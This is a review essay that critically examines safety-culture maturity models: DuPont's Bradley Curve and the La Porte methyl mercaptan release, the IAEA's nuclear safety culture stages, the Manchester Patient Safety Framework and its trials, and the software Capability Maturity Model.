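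Low injury rates may also raise survey scores. Employees usually know whether anyone has been hurt recently, and DuPont's consultants recommend celebrating periods without injuries. After two years without an injury, staff may rate their managers highly partly because no one was hurt. A better test would check whether this year's scores predict next year's injuries, after controlling for last year's injuries. dss+ advises clients to repeat the survey every two or three years, so it should have much of the data for this test.

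The type of work could also explain part of the correlation. A sample from 64 industries may mix laboratories with steelworks, and laboratory staff may have both fewer injuries and a better opinion of their managers. dss+ compares each client with others in its industry, so it could report the correlation for each industry, but the published accounts do not give those figures.

Stewart, in *Managing for World Class Safety*, surveyed 700 people at five of the world's safest companies and five with very poor safety. Comparing such extremes is a good way to find out whether two groups differ, but it exaggerates how closely culture and injuries are related across ordinary companies. If the true correlation were −0.3, a sample drawn only from the safest and least safe tenths of companies would show about −0.5. DuPont's sample was wider. DuPont says it included "best" and "worst" performers but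 doesn't say how many.

Most of DuPont's data come from clients, who differ from other companies and from one another. Perstorp's *Collaboration with DuPont on global safety project* reports that the chemical maker had its staff surveyed at the start of a safety project in 2018, and that more than 85 per cent responded. Process Technology Online's *Safety as a building block for success* describes how Rain Carbon already had few reportable injuries when it set out to reach zero with DuPont's help. Other companies probably call in consultants after a bad year. If a plant that averages two injuries a year has five and then hires a consultant, it should expect about two the following year even if the consultant does nothing. If satisfied clients are more likely to come back for a second survey, the repeat surveys will also overstate how much clients in general improve.

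### The La Porte accident

On 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of highly toxic methyl mercaptan escaped at DuPont's La Porte plant, which used it to make insecticide. Three operators and a shift supervisor died. The CSB traced the release to flawed engineering and inadequate safeguards.

Methyl mercaptan and water had formed a solid that blocked a feed pipe. Technical staff planned to clear it by heating the pipe, but did not analyse the hazards or write a procedure. The blockage cleared without the workers realising, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into pipes meant for waste gas. Liquid had been collecting in those pipes for years because of a design fault, and operators had daily instructions to drain it inside the building. That night, workers responded to high pressure in the pipes by draining them as usual.

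The building's gas detectors were set to alarm at 25 parts per million, although the legal ceiling for exposure was 10. The alarms appeared in the control room but not where people were working. Operators were used to the smell and often confirmed leaks by sniffing for them. An outside audit in 2007 had passed the detection system only because the building had one.

The plant's last culture survey before the accident was in 2012 and rated it "World Class". DuPont uses this category for organisations that lead their industry in safety performance "as a direct result" of their safety focus and leadership. The definition covers both safety performance and its cause, but a site could earn the rating by scoring 80 on a survey of its own staff. The survey covered 12 of the 22 elements in DuPont's safety management system and left out those on process safety, such as the control of changes to equipment.

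Some of the employees' written comments were far less favourable than the score. An operator wrote that some supervisors ignored it when workers put production ahead of safety. Another employee thought that "real" process safety had suffered while the site focused on producing documents, and that its processes might have become less safe. The CSB found that the plant did not use these comments to change its process safety culture. In July 2014, four months before the accident, a front-line supervisor told a consultant that the plant spent its time keeping the number of incidents down: "We just have to make it look good."

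The CSB argues that a formal assessment of process safety culture, followed by effective action, might have exposed the weaknesses behind the accident. This is plausible, but managers had already received at least one clear, unsolicited warning about process safety, so an assessment would have helped only if someone had acted on its findings.

### Was the curve only for personal safety?

DuPont's defenders can reply that the accident does not count against the curve, because Bradley and the Discovery Team built it to reduce injuries to individual workers. There is evidence for this. The CSB (2015) credited DuPont with good personal safety performance in a briefing on the accident, and accepted in its final report that DuPont did not intend the survey to measure process safety. DuPont's corporate standard recommended that each site assess its process safety culture separately, but La Porte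 had not done so. One accident also cannot refute a correlation across 1,800 sites.

But DuPont's consultants also applied the curve's four stages to process safety. *A Key Factor In Hazardous Processes* (Soczek, 2011), presented at an international congress on the subject, described the model as "calibrated against performance". DuPont reports calibrating it against the recordable injury rate, which by the CSB's account excludes deaths, so the four deaths at La Porte would not have moved the plant up the curve's vertical axis.

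The descriptions of the stages also suit personal safety much better than process safety. A roofer can see a loose strap, so self-discipline and care for colleagues can prevent a fall. The operators at La Porte could not see that a blockage had cleared inside a pipe, and draining the waste-gas line was part of their instructions. A conscientious crew that looked out for one another could still have opened the same valves. Preventing the release depended more on engineers and managers, who could have redesigned the pipes.

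The consultants knew about the gap, and after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 they wrote 13 questions on process safety, which they offered to clients as an optional part of the survey. DuPont chose not to use the questions at its own plants until 2017, when it expanded the set to 14 and required every site to assess its process safety culture. If DuPont, which invented the curve, could treat a good score on personal safety as sufficient, its clients could too.

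The new questions need to be tested separately against process accidents, because injury rates cannot show whether they work. Fatal releases are too rare for this test, but smaller leaks are more common, and the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade body, has required its members to report certain leaks since 2018. dss+ could check whether sites that give better answers on process safety later have fewer of these leaks.

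## The IAEA's three stages of nuclear safety culture

The IAEA's 1998 report on developing safety culture defines its three stages mainly by how people think and work, so an assessor can assign a nuclear plant to a stage without counting accidents. DuPont calibrated the Bradley Curve against workers' injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of a reactor accident. Specialists from 13 countries, including regulators, plant operators and engineers, contributed to the IAEA report. They wrote that three stages "seem to emerge", but gave no data on plants that had moved from one to the next.

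The contributors had regulators in mind as well as operators. An industrial maturity model helps a company choose what to change next. A regulator has to decide how closely to inspect the company and what to look for, and would like to know whether those decisions should depend on the company's stage.

### One shutdown at three plants

The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002), a training guide, calls the stages rule-based, goal-based and improvement-based. The differences are easiest to see in how a plant responds to an unplanned shutdown. Suppose a reactor has three pressure sensors and shuts down automatically if any two of them signal a fault. One sensor is under repair and already signalling a fault, but nobody has told the technician who starts testing another. The test triggers a second fault signal, and the reactor shuts down. Nobody is hurt, and the plant loses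 a day's production.

At a *rule-based* plant, people see safety as something the regulator demands and think complying is enough. Managers blame the technician for not checking the other sensors. The maintenance and operations departments, which rarely talk, blame each other. The plant restarts, and the next technician could make the same mistake.

At a *goal-based* plant, managers want good safety performance even when the regulator isn't pressing for it. They set targets, such as no more than one unplanned shutdown a year. After this shutdown, they add a signature to the test procedure and retrain the technicians. But if the two departments keep separate schedules, a different test may shut the reactor down next year. According to the IAEA, managers at this stage don't understand why added controls don't produce the results they expected. Shell's managers had a similar experience when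 their injury rate levelled off.

At an *improvement-based* plant, managers ask why the technician didn't know about the repair before starting the test. They discover the separate schedules, combine them with the help of the people who use them, and tell other plants what they found.

The table paraphrases the 1998 report's markers for each stage.

| | Rule-based | Goal-based | Improvement-based |
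|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Managers blame whoever broke the rule | Managers add controls and retraining, and blame people a little less | Managers try to understand what happened and change the process |
| Departments | They communicate poorly and compete | Managers encourage joint teams | They collaborate, with managers' support |
| Rewards | For obedience and results, whatever the long-term consequences | For exceeding goals, whatever the long-term consequences | For improving processes and supporting others, as well as for results |
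| Planning | People react to each problem as it occurs | People deal mainly with day-to-day matters | People anticipate problems and plan further ahead |
| Regulator | Managers are wary or hostile | Managers keep a cautious distance | Managers work with the regulator |

Rewards change little between the rule-based and goal-based stages, and this can be dangerous. If a plant pays a bonus for few unplanned shutdowns, operators may keep running a reactor they should shut down.

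The IAEA uses a learning cycle adapted from the educational theorist David Kolb to explain how organisations develop. People review an experience, form an idea for a change, try it, and then review the result. At the rule-based stage they consider only technical solutions. Later they consider procedures and retraining, and finally behaviour and culture. The cycle doesn't explain why a plant's managers would start to consider a wider range of solutions. The IAEA attributes that to visible commitment from whoever leads the organisation.

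The 1998 report also suggests practices for each stage. Managers might hold joint safety meetings with employees at a rule-based plant, introduce root cause analysis at a goal-based plant, and compare an improvement-based plant with the best organisations elsewhere. The IAEA offers this as general advice because it considers cultural change too complex for universal guidance.

### Rules that a plant must keep

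INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, takes a more favourable view of the rule-based stage in *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002). It says that plants at this stage become safer mainly through better engineering and basic procedures for controlling hazards. It regards both good engineering and a culture of compliance as prerequisites for good safety, and it warns organisations aiming for the last stage not to overlook the earlier ones or the importance of going through them first.

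This makes the lowest stage quite different from the pathological stage of the Hudson–Parker ladder, where people care only about not getting caught. A rule-based plant obeys the law, as a company at Fleming's lowest stage does. But the 1998 description of the rule-based stage also includes blame, rivalry between departments and a view of safety as a nuisance. A plant should drop these traits but keep the rules. A new plant could start with good rules and no habit of blame, much as Shell's new ventures started with a safety system in place.

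Strict obedience can also be a weakness. In the IAEA's example, staff in a country where people readily accept large differences in status may follow procedures closely, which usually helps. But if a hazard changes unexpectedly, they may keep following an instruction that has become dangerous. They should instead stop and consult a manager, without fear of criticism.

INSAG suggests that an organisation place itself among the stages by asking how far it relies on high engineering standards for safety, whether it has clear safety goals and a comprehensive management system, and whether most people, at all levels, are routinely involved in improving safety. INSAG says, without giving figures, that in its experience most nuclear organisations can answer the first two questions fairly positively, but fewer can do so for the last.

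### Plants at several stages at once

The stages can overlap, according to both INSAG and the 1998 report. INSAG calls the scheme "simple and idealized" and notes that some parts of an organisation may be ahead of others. For example, a plant's operations department might investigate its mistakes carefully while its maintenance department still looks for someone to blame.

The 2002 training guide nevertheless includes a method for assigning an organisation to a single stage. Assessors consider five factors: how the organisation views mistakes, how far ahead it looks, what managers do, how people handle conflict, and how the organisation views its people. They choose a stage for each factor, then assign the organisation the stage they chose most often. According to the guide, one stage will generally be chosen more often than the others.

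This is weak evidence that the features of a stage belong together. If someone picked a stage for each factor at random, one stage would still be chosen more often than either of the others in 153 of the 243 possible sets of answers, or 63 per cent. The method can also hide a serious weakness, because a plant that punishes mistakes but does well on the other four factors would count as improvement-based even if its staff concealed their errors. When the rule-based and improvement-based stages tie, assessors following the guide draw an arrow between them, which makes the plant hard to place in an ordered sequence.

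The 1998 report states that no composite measure of safety culture exists and that nobody is likely to find one. It recommends tracking behaviour, attitudes and beliefs separately, which would let managers see that people had become more willing to report mistakes even if their attitude to production targets had not changed.

The IAEA gives no timetable for moving between stages. Past experience suggested change could be slow, although the IAEA hoped organisations would move faster once they could learn from one another. It also sensibly advised them to let each change take effect, because too many initiatives at once can destabilise an organisation. Without a timetable, however, managers cannot tell from the model whether a plant that has been goal-based for ten years is stuck.

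### Signs of decline

A plant in decline does not simply go back through the three stages. INSAG describes a separate pattern that begins with success:

- **Overconfidence.** Good results and praise from outside make people too satisfied with the plant's safety.
- **Complacency.** Minor events begin to occur. Managers do not assess them properly, and delay or cancel some improvements.
- **Denial.** Events become more frequent and some are more serious, but managers treat them as isolated cases and reject the findings of internal audits.
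- **Danger.** A few events could have been severe. Managers and staff dismiss criticism as biased, and those responsible for oversight are often afraid to confront them.
- **Collapse.** The problems are obvious to everyone. The regulator has to carry out special evaluations, and the plant usually needs new managers and a very expensive improvement programme.

INSAG wants plants to recognise the decline no later than early in the denial phase. A high rating may make this harder, because people at a plant that has just rated itself improvement-based have a new reason to be overconfident.

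The 1998 report lists signs that an inspector can check, such as overdue procedure reviews, sustained overtime and repeated requests for exemption from regulatory requirements. A request made just before a restart is especially awkward because the regulator must either grant it or delay production, and the plant's poor planning gets less attention than it should.

Another sign is a growing backlog of corrective actions, the repairs and changes that a plant has decided to make but has not finished. The report measures it with an index:

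Corrective action index = 100 × √(quantity index × time index)

The quantity index compares the number of unfinished actions with the number at a starting date, and the time index compares their average age with the average at that date. In the report's worked example, the number of actions rises from 30 to 40 over four months, but their average age falls from 40 days to about 23, so the combined index falls from 100 to 88. This is reasonable, since the organisation may be finding more problems and fixing them faster. But managers could also lower the index by closing actions before anyone had fixed the problem.

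Event counts are harder to interpret. The IAEA expects reports to increase when staff become more alert and less afraid of blame, while INSAG treats a growing number of minor events as a sign of decline. INSAG suggests comparing near misses with events that had real consequences, which helps to distinguish better reporting from declining safety. Near misses are usually at least ten times as common. If a plant's reported near misses rise from 100 to 200 while events with real consequences stay at 10, its staff are probably reporting more. If events with real consequences rise from 10 to 20 while reported near misses stay at 100, its safety is probably getting worse.

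### What the stages mean for regulators

The 1998 report describes three approaches to regulation. In a *compliance-based* approach, inspectors apply the same explicit requirements to every plant. After the sensor test, they would check whether the technician had followed the procedure. In an *outcome-based* approach, they track indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and investigate when these worsen. In a *process-based* approach, they ask the plant to justify how it organises work, including how it schedules tests, and to show how it finds its own mistakes.

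The IAEA does not pair these approaches with the three stages, although they seem to correspond. It says that regulators can combine all three approaches and that the best approach depends partly on national culture. It comes closest to linking oversight to maturity when it suggests that, at plants with effective safety management, regulators may need only to inspect the control processes and selectively check the results.

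There are good reasons not to go further. A rule-based plant needs inspectors who check compliance, but according to the 2002 training guide, inspectors interested only in compliance can slow the development of safety culture. The plant may come to see safety as purely technical, as people at a rule-based plant already do. Lighter inspection for improvement-based plants carries the same risk as Hudson's proposal for advanced companies, because an overconfident plant may look better than it is. Outcome indicators cannot show whether a plant is as good as it looks, since in the IAEA's view they are often too easy to manipulate or too insensitive to reveal problems early.

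INSAG adds that regulators cannot directly regulate safety culture, although their actions affect it. For example, a plant that encourages reporting will probably disclose more failures. If the regulator penalizes the plant for them, managers have a reason to discourage further reporting.

### From stages to traits

By 2002 the IAEA was looking beyond the stages. Its training guide drew on the psychologist Edgar Schein, who distinguished between what a visitor can observe in an organisation, the values it professes, and the assumptions its members take for granted. A plant's managers might profess that errors are opportunities to learn while assuming that carelessness causes accidents. If a technician admitted to a mistake that shut down the plant, they would thank the technician for being honest and then order a course on paying attention. An assessor who relied on what the managers professed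 would place the plant at too high a stage. The IAEA wrote that this deeper study of culture supplemented its earlier work.

The IAEA's later guidance describes the traits of a strong safety culture without arranging them in stages. National regulators had their own lists of traits, such as the one in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. The IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), a working document without official status, offered a common list. The IAEA describes it as a set of overarching principles, not a checklist, and recommends that each industry adapt it.

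The IAEA's draft safety guide *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2023) includes a framework based on this model, intended to bring different countries' models closer together. One of the framework's traits is a questioning attitude, which includes stopping when uncertain and seeking advice. An assessor could ask whether the technician would have felt free to delay the test and check on the other sensors. The draft calls for both self-assessments and independent assessments, using several methods, such as interviews, observation and surveys. The results should show which parts of the culture help safety and which harm it.

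The draft's sections on culture and assessment do not mention the three stages or explain their absence. But the IAEA has not withdrawn the stages, and its catalogue still offers its 1998 report and the INSAG report for download. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, also continued to recommend a three-stage model in its 2018 *REGDOC-2.1.2, Safety Culture*. The document requires nuclear power plants to assess their safety culture at least every five years. It suggests using the stages, alongside five characteristics adapted from IAEA guidance, to set a baseline and track changes.

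Traits have practical advantages that may explain the change. Assessors can report that a plant follows its procedures well but discourages people from raising concerns, without choosing one stage for the whole plant. They also don't have to assume that plants improve in a particular order. But a list of traits gives the manager of a badly run plant little help in deciding where to start. The 1998 report tried to provide that help by suggesting practices for each stage.

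## The Manchester Patient Safety Framework

Dianne Parker, who had helped develop the Hudson–Parker ladder, brought its five stages into British healthcare. With Sue Kirk and other colleagues at the University of Manchester, she wrote descriptions of general practices, and later of hospitals, at each stage. In the *Manchester Patient Safety Framework (MaPSaF)*, Parker, Kirk and colleagues (2006) rule out using the framework "for performance management or assessment purposes", or to blame a team whose culture is immature. Teams are supposed to use the stages to start a conversation about how they work.

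### From oil companies to general practice

The Manchester team chose nine dimensions, such as how a practice investigates incidents and how it trains its staff, based on published research and comments from five national experts. They then interviewed 30 clinicians and managers from six primary care trusts in north-west England, the NHS bodies that planned local health services at the time. The interviewers explained the five stages and asked what an organisation at each stage would look like on each dimension. As with the ladder, the interviews cannot show that there are five stages, because the interviewers gave participants those stages at the start.

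Interviewees easily described reactive and calculative organisations, and some thought these were the usual kinds in primary care. They had more trouble describing the generative stage, which many considered unattainable. Some doubted that a pathological organisation could exist in the closely managed NHS, and one thought people might find the word "pathological" insulting. The descriptions of the top and bottom stages are therefore probably based more on imagination than those of the middle stages.

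Focus groups of senior managers and clinical specialists revised the dimensions for the hospital version, increasing their number to ten. This version keeps the word "pathological" but also labels the stages A to E, and it restores Westrum's term "bureaucratic" for the middle one. It also covers the people who get hurt in much more detail. After an incident, a proactive hospital is honest with the patient if the harm was severe or fatal, while a generative hospital is honest about every incident, however slight. Parker and colleagues also expect a generative hospital to need fewer protocols over time because good practice has become second nature, but this feature is more doubtful. INSAG advised nuclear plants to keep the rules as they mature, and a surgical team that drops a checklist because everyone is alert may be overconfident.

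Other versions followed. NPSA's *Manchester Patient Safety Framework* (2006) mentions adaptations for mental health and ambulance teams. Six community pharmacists helped produce a pharmacy version with eight dimensions, which *Organizational conditions for engagement in quality and safety improvement* describes as a learning and development aid. The care home version needed the most rewriting. In *Assessing the safety culture of care homes*, Marshall, Cruickshank and colleagues (2017) had to change its length, language and content considerably before staff found it acceptable, and they renamed it "Culture is Key". This is useful evidence on the transfer claim, because the five stages moved easily from oil companies to care homes while the descriptions that make them usable in practice had to be rewritten.

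### How a session works

A session usually takes one to two hours. *A comparative assessment of two tools designed to support patient safety culture* describes workshops for up to 12 staff with a trained moderator. In *Infection prevention control and organisational patient safety culture*, the plan for a hospital study, the researchers say they will reassure participants that the workshop is not a performance management exercise.

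Under the hospital instructions, each person first reads the five descriptions for each dimension and privately chooses the one that fits best, without anyone knowing what the manager has chosen. They mark their choices with a T for the team or an O for the whole organisation, and may tick two descriptions if they can't decide. Then they compare answers. Some facilitators have people do this in pairs before the whole group meets. In Dutch workshops the pairs came from the same profession, so two junior nurses, for example, could find out that they agreed before speaking in front of a doctor.

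In this invented example, five people on a hospital ward rate the dimension "recording incidents" by stage, from 1 (pathological) to 5 (generative).

| Person | Stage chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ward manager | 4, proactive | Reports have risen from 10 to 25 a month |
| Consultant | 4, proactive | The monthly meeting always discusses the reports |
| Day nurse | 3, bureaucratic | The form is long and nobody replies |
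| Night nurse | 2, reactive | A colleague reported a wrong dose and got a reprimand |
| Healthcare assistant | 2, reactive | Nobody has explained how to report anything |

The average is exactly 3, so a scored version would call the ward bureaucratic, although only one of the five people chose that stage. The average also leaves out what the group needs to discuss. The manager did not know about the reprimand, and the night nurse did not know that anyone read the reports. The manager checks and finds that only 5 of last month's 25 reports received a reply. The group agrees that the manager will answer every report within a week, that a senior nurse will show the assistants how to report, and that they will count the replies again in three months.

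The instructions also tell teams to see whether they can reach a consensus on each dimension. If the night nurse accepts "proactive" just to reach agreement, the group will lose the information it met to find. A facilitator would do better to write down both ratings.

### What the studies measured

The Manchester team tested the original framework with 33 further interviews and 14 focus groups of 3 to 12 people, mainly to assess face validity, meaning whether the descriptions looked right to those who would use them. Participants found the descriptions easy to understand and true to their experience. Some said they had never thought of teamwork or communication as part of patient safety. But managers had nominated many of the participants, and the trusts in the first phase had volunteered, so less willing staff might have judged the framework less favourably.

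In the focus groups, junior staff consistently rated their trust as less mature than senior staff did, and the gap between ranks seemed larger than the gap between professions. Junior staff attributed the gap to senior managers' lack of hands-on experience and inconsistent communication, while senior staff thought junior staff didn't know about the improvements under way. Both explanations could be right. Teams also always rated themselves above their trust, which may reflect real frustration with management but could also happen because people judge their own work generously.

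Some hospitals want to score their safety culture as well as discuss it, and Accreditation Canada requires the Canadian hospitals it accredits to measure theirs. *Assessment of Safety Culture Maturity in a Hospital Setting* (Law, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2010) reports a pilot of a questionnaire based on the Manchester framework. Each of its 24 questions has five statements, one for each stage, in shuffled order. In earlier tests, health professionals had ranked the statements by maturity, and the researchers had dropped some questions because the rankings disagreed. The pilot covered four programmes at Hamilton Health Sciences in Ontario, where 163 of 360 staff replied, only about four of them physicians.

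The researchers gave each area the highest stage that at least 66 per cent of respondents had chosen or exceeded. Priority given to safety was rated proactive, and personnel management reactive. Recording incidents missed the proactive stage by 0.16 of a percentage point and was rated bureaucratic. With so few respondents, one different answer could have moved it up a stage. Leaders said the summaries helped them see what to improve, but the researchers did not compare the scores with another survey, with observation of the wards or with harm to patients. Law and colleagues called for more testing of the questionnaire.

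Randomised trials give better evidence of the sessions' effects. Dutch researchers assigned 30 general practices to three groups. The first completed a safety culture questionnaire, the second completed it and held a three-and-a-half-hour workshop that used two of the Manchester dimensions, and the third did neither. Two practices dropped out, and the researchers moved one control practice into the workshop group. A year later, annual incident reports had risen from 70 to 224 in the workshop practices and fallen from 18 to 4 in the control practices. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that a workshop practice reported 42 times as many incidents as a control practice (95 per cent confidence interval about 10 to 178).

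The figure of 42 deserves little weight because it depends on control practices that reported almost nothing. The direction of the effect is more convincing, since reports rose in eight of the nine workshop practices. But most of the workshops ended with a plan to introduce or revive a reporting procedure, so the increase mainly shows that practices carried out their plans, which is useful to know because many plans are never carried out. Staff answers to the culture questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups after a year, although the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. The workshop also included teaching about human error and feedback from the questionnaire, so it is unclear how much the five stages contributed.

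A German trial had a similar result. According to the systematic review *Patient safety and safety culture in primary health care*, researchers tested the Frankfurt Patient Safety Matrix, a German adaptation of the Manchester framework, in 60 general practices. Incident reporting improved, but there was no measurable improvement in error management. The teams using the matrix met three times over nine months and chose about ten actions per practice. After a year they averaged 4.85 incident reports, against 3.10 in the control practices. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 4.5 per cent of trials, but this trial compared the groups on at least 14 outcomes. If those outcomes were independent, chance would produce at least one gap that unlikely in about half of such trials. The Dutch result makes chance a less likely explanation.

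None of these studies measured whether fewer patients came to harm. The Dutch researchers did ask practices how many of their incidents had hurt someone, but harm was not one of the trial's outcomes, and they left open whether practices that changed their behaviour give better care. Incident reports can't show whether harm fell, because a successful session should make people report more. Researchers would have to look for harm independently, for example by having outside clinicians review a random sample of patient records. If 2 per cent of records showed preventable harm and the sessions cut this by a quarter, a trial would need nearly 11,000 records in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need even more because patients of the same practice tend to receive similar care.

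### Can a poor measure start a good discussion?

The case for the Manchester approach is that ratings can be useful for discussion even when they are unreliable as measurements. The discussion is meant to bring out disagreements, such as two people rating the same ward differently. The gap between junior and senior staff in the original focus groups was probably the most useful thing those groups learned, though it would be a serious flaw in an instrument used for inspection.

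Scoring can also spoil the discussion. If a ward's stage affected its funding or its manager's prospects, the manager would have a reason to choose "proactive" and the night nurse a reason to keep quiet. Churruca, Ellis and colleagues (2021) argue, like Glendon and Stanton, that surveys alone miss the deeper parts of a culture. Their review, *Dimensions of safety culture*, found that 95.5 per cent of 694 studies of safety culture in hospitals relied on surveys alone. The few that used interviews or observation were more likely to identify things such as improvisation and the pressures of a particular workplace. A good discussion could bring these out too, although people may be less frank with their manager in the room than with a researcher.

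The obvious objection is that without measurement, no one can tell whether the discussion helped. Staff may feel that they understand one another better after a session and then work exactly as before. The framework's instructions rule out assessment, yet they also recommend using it to evaluate attempts to change a team's culture. A team that did this by comparing its ratings before and after would be using the stages as a measurement. The comparison could easily mislead, because a team that has become more honest may rate itself lower the second time.

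This objection is right about the ratings, but a team can measure the effect of a session without them. The invented ward could count replies to incident reports. If 5 of 25 reports received a reply before the session and 22 of 25 do three months later, the discussion had an effect, whichever stage the staff now choose. The Dutch trial similarly counted reports, on a larger scale. Such counts show whether people did what they agreed to do, but finding out whether patients are safer as a result requires counting harm.

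A facilitator could instead bring the same people together for two hours and ask what they would be afraid to report, without mentioning stages. The stage descriptions may plausibly improve on this by letting a nervous assistant point to a sentence instead of accusing someone, and by showing what better practice would look like. The Dutch trial could not test whether they do, because its control practices had no workshop.

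### After the National Patient Safety Agency

The National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), the NHS body responsible for learning from incidents, did much to spread the framework in Britain. The agency had made building a safety culture the first of its "seven steps" to patient safety, and it distributed the framework with a guide for facilitators. It was well placed to promote a tool for discussion because, as the framework states, it was not a regulator. A regulator would have found it harder to persuade staff that their answers had no consequences.

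The agency closed in 2012, and its patient safety work passed to the organisation that became NHS England. The framework lost its national sponsor but stayed in use. The Royal College of General Practitioners included it in an online patient safety toolkit, and EURIPA, a network for rural doctors in Europe, adapted it to help practices reflect on their own culture.

NHS England now encourages staff to talk about safety without using the five stages. Its guide *Improving patient safety culture* recommends discussion cards and "safety huddles", in which staff meet for a few minutes at a fixed time to talk about the patients most at risk. The guide does not mention the Manchester framework, but it includes the writer Timothy Clark's four stages of psychological safety, which run from feeling included to feeling able to challenge people in power. It also reports that huddles in Yorkshire and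 the Humber have prevented more than 6,000 falls. Wards can count falls, and the Manchester studies lack a result of this kind. However, the guide describes no comparison group, so the huddles may not have prevented all of them.

*Reifegradmodelle zur Beurteilung einer Just Culture*, an annex from Switzerland's Federal Office of Public Health (BAG), lists the framework first among maturity models for assessing whether an organisation treats staff fairly after mistakes. The Manchester team, however, had ruled out using it for assessment.

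## Capability maturity models in software and AI governance

Unlike the Manchester team, software engineers built their maturity model largely to assess organisations. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on what became the Capability Maturity Model in 1986, after the US government asked for a way to judge its software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) sets out the model in full.

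This model rates the maturity of processes, meaning the activities and methods that people use to develop and maintain software. An inspector can check processes directly, unlike whether managers care about quality, which an inspector can't observe directly. For example, the inspector can ask for the written procedure for estimating a program's size and the last three estimates, and check whether staff followed the procedure.

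Processes may also last longer than attitudes. At an immature company, a strong manager may resist pressure to take shortcuts, but the resistance ends when that manager leaves. Paulk and colleagues wanted companies to build good practice into policies, training and organisational structure, so that it would continue after the people who introduced it had left.

### Eighteen process areas

The model has five stages, adapted from Crosby's quality grid. Every stage above the first has its own process areas, 18 in all.

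| Stage | How people work | Process areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | People improvise, and success depends on individuals | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Managers plan and track each project, so they can repeat earlier successes | Requirements, project planning, project tracking, subcontractors, quality assurance, control of versions and changes |
| 3. Defined | Every project uses a tailored version of one standard process | Responsibility for processes, process definition, training, integrated management, engineering, coordination between groups, peer review |
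| 4. Managed | Staff measure the process and the product, and keep both within set limits | Quantitative process management, quality management |
| 5. Optimising | Staff use the measurements to keep improving the process | Defect prevention, new technology, process change |

Each process area has goals, and each goal has practices that help to meet it. For example, one goal of project planning is to have documented estimates. One practice for meeting it is to estimate a program's size by a written procedure, which would normally include using data from past projects and recording assumptions. A company may meet the goal in another way, so assessors still have to use judgment.

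To reach a stage, a company must meet every goal of every process area at that stage. A company that fails one area at stage 2 stays at stage 1, however well it does elsewhere. This is much stricter than the IAEA's method, which assigns a plant its most common stage.

The strict rule prevents a company from hiding a serious weakness behind its strengths, but it also makes the rating sensitive to small errors. Suppose assessors judge each area correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A company that meets every goal would have a 74 per cent chance of passing all six areas at stage 2, and a 40 per cent chance of passing all 18.

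The alternative is to rate each area separately. Suppose two companies both manage their subcontractors badly, but the first meets the goals of the other 17 areas and the second meets none. A staged rating puts both at stage 1, although a customer should not treat them as equals. With separate ratings, the customer can see that the first company has only one weakness, and can ask how much of the work subcontractors will do.

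The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) combined software with systems engineering. It came in a "staged" version, which kept the five stages, and a "continuous" version, which rated each area on its own scale. The continuous version has the same drawback as the IAEA's list of traits: it doesn't specify where a manager should start.

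### How assessors reach a rating

An assessment starts with a team of trained software professionals. People at the site fill in a questionnaire, and the team uses their answers to decide what to investigate. The team then visits the site, interviews staff and reads documents. Finally, it reports the site's strengths and weaknesses and the areas in which the site meets the goals. Paulk and colleagues complained that users of an early questionnaire too often treated it as the model itself.

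The same model serves two purposes. A company can invite a team in to help it improve, and those discussions are meant to be open and collaborative. A customer can also send a team to evaluate a bidder. That visit is closer to an audit and money depends on the result, so staff have less reason to be frank.

Paulk and colleagues accepted that two appraisals of the same company might differ even with the same method. One team might examine a whole division and another a single product line, or they might pick different projects. A company's stage therefore depends partly on which parts of it the assessors examine.

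### Why management comes before engineering

Paulk and colleagues argue, more specifically than Hudson, that skipping stages is counterproductive. If a company at stage 1 introduces a standard engineering process, its project managers usually abandon it as soon as they fall behind schedule. They first need to learn to make realistic commitments, which is the aim of stage 2. Measurements collected before stage 3 are hard to compare because each project works differently. Until a process is stable, which is the aim of stage 4, nobody can tell whether a change has improved it or the figures have only varied by chance.

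This argument supports introducing some practices before others, but it doesn't require a company to adopt them one stage at a time. Paulk and colleagues say that a company at stage 1 may benefit from peer reviews, which belong to stage 3, or from trying new technology, which belongs to stage 5. They also often advise companies at stage 1 to set up a group responsible for processes, another stage 3 practice. But they deny that adopting such practices early puts a company at the higher stage. They expected the move from stage 1 to stage 2 to take up to several years, and each later move about two.

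In 1993, the top two stages had little evidence to support them. Few software organisations had reached them, so Paulk and colleagues defined them largely by analogy with other industries, especially manufacturing. They admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because a factory makes the same item many times, while a software team is mostly designing something new.

### The evidence from software firms

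Software is a good place to test whether higher maturity leads to better outcomes because defects, unlike major explosions, are common enough to count. A large program may have hundreds of defects during development.

Most of the early evidence came from companies reporting good results. *After the Appraisal* (Goldenson and Herbsleb, 1995) cites a review of 13 organisations that had gained between four and almost nine dollars for every dollar spent on improvement. Because successful companies are more likely to publish their results, Goldenson and Herbsleb surveyed a wider group. They contacted people at organisations in the United States and Canada one to three years after an assessment, and received 138 replies covering 56 of 61 assessments.

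At stage 1, 39 per cent of respondents called their organisation good or excellent at meeting schedules, compared with 80 per cent at stage 3. Eight per cent of those at stage 1 called their products excellent, compared with almost two-thirds at stage 3. Improvement was steady except in customer satisfaction, which was lower at stage 2 than at stage 1.

These differences are large, but the same people estimated their organisation's current stage and judged its performance. Someone proud of reaching stage 3 may also rate the organisation's products generously. Managers, senior developers and process specialists gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that a few enthusiasts produced the result. But every respondent at stage 3 worked for a government contractor, so part of the gap may reflect the kind of work. When Goldenson and Herbsleb left the contractors out, higher stages were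 still associated with better results on schedules, budgets and morale.

Later studies used project records instead of opinions. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 software products from one large company. Products developed at higher maturity stages had higher quality. The extra processes took effort, but better quality saved the company more time and effort than they required.

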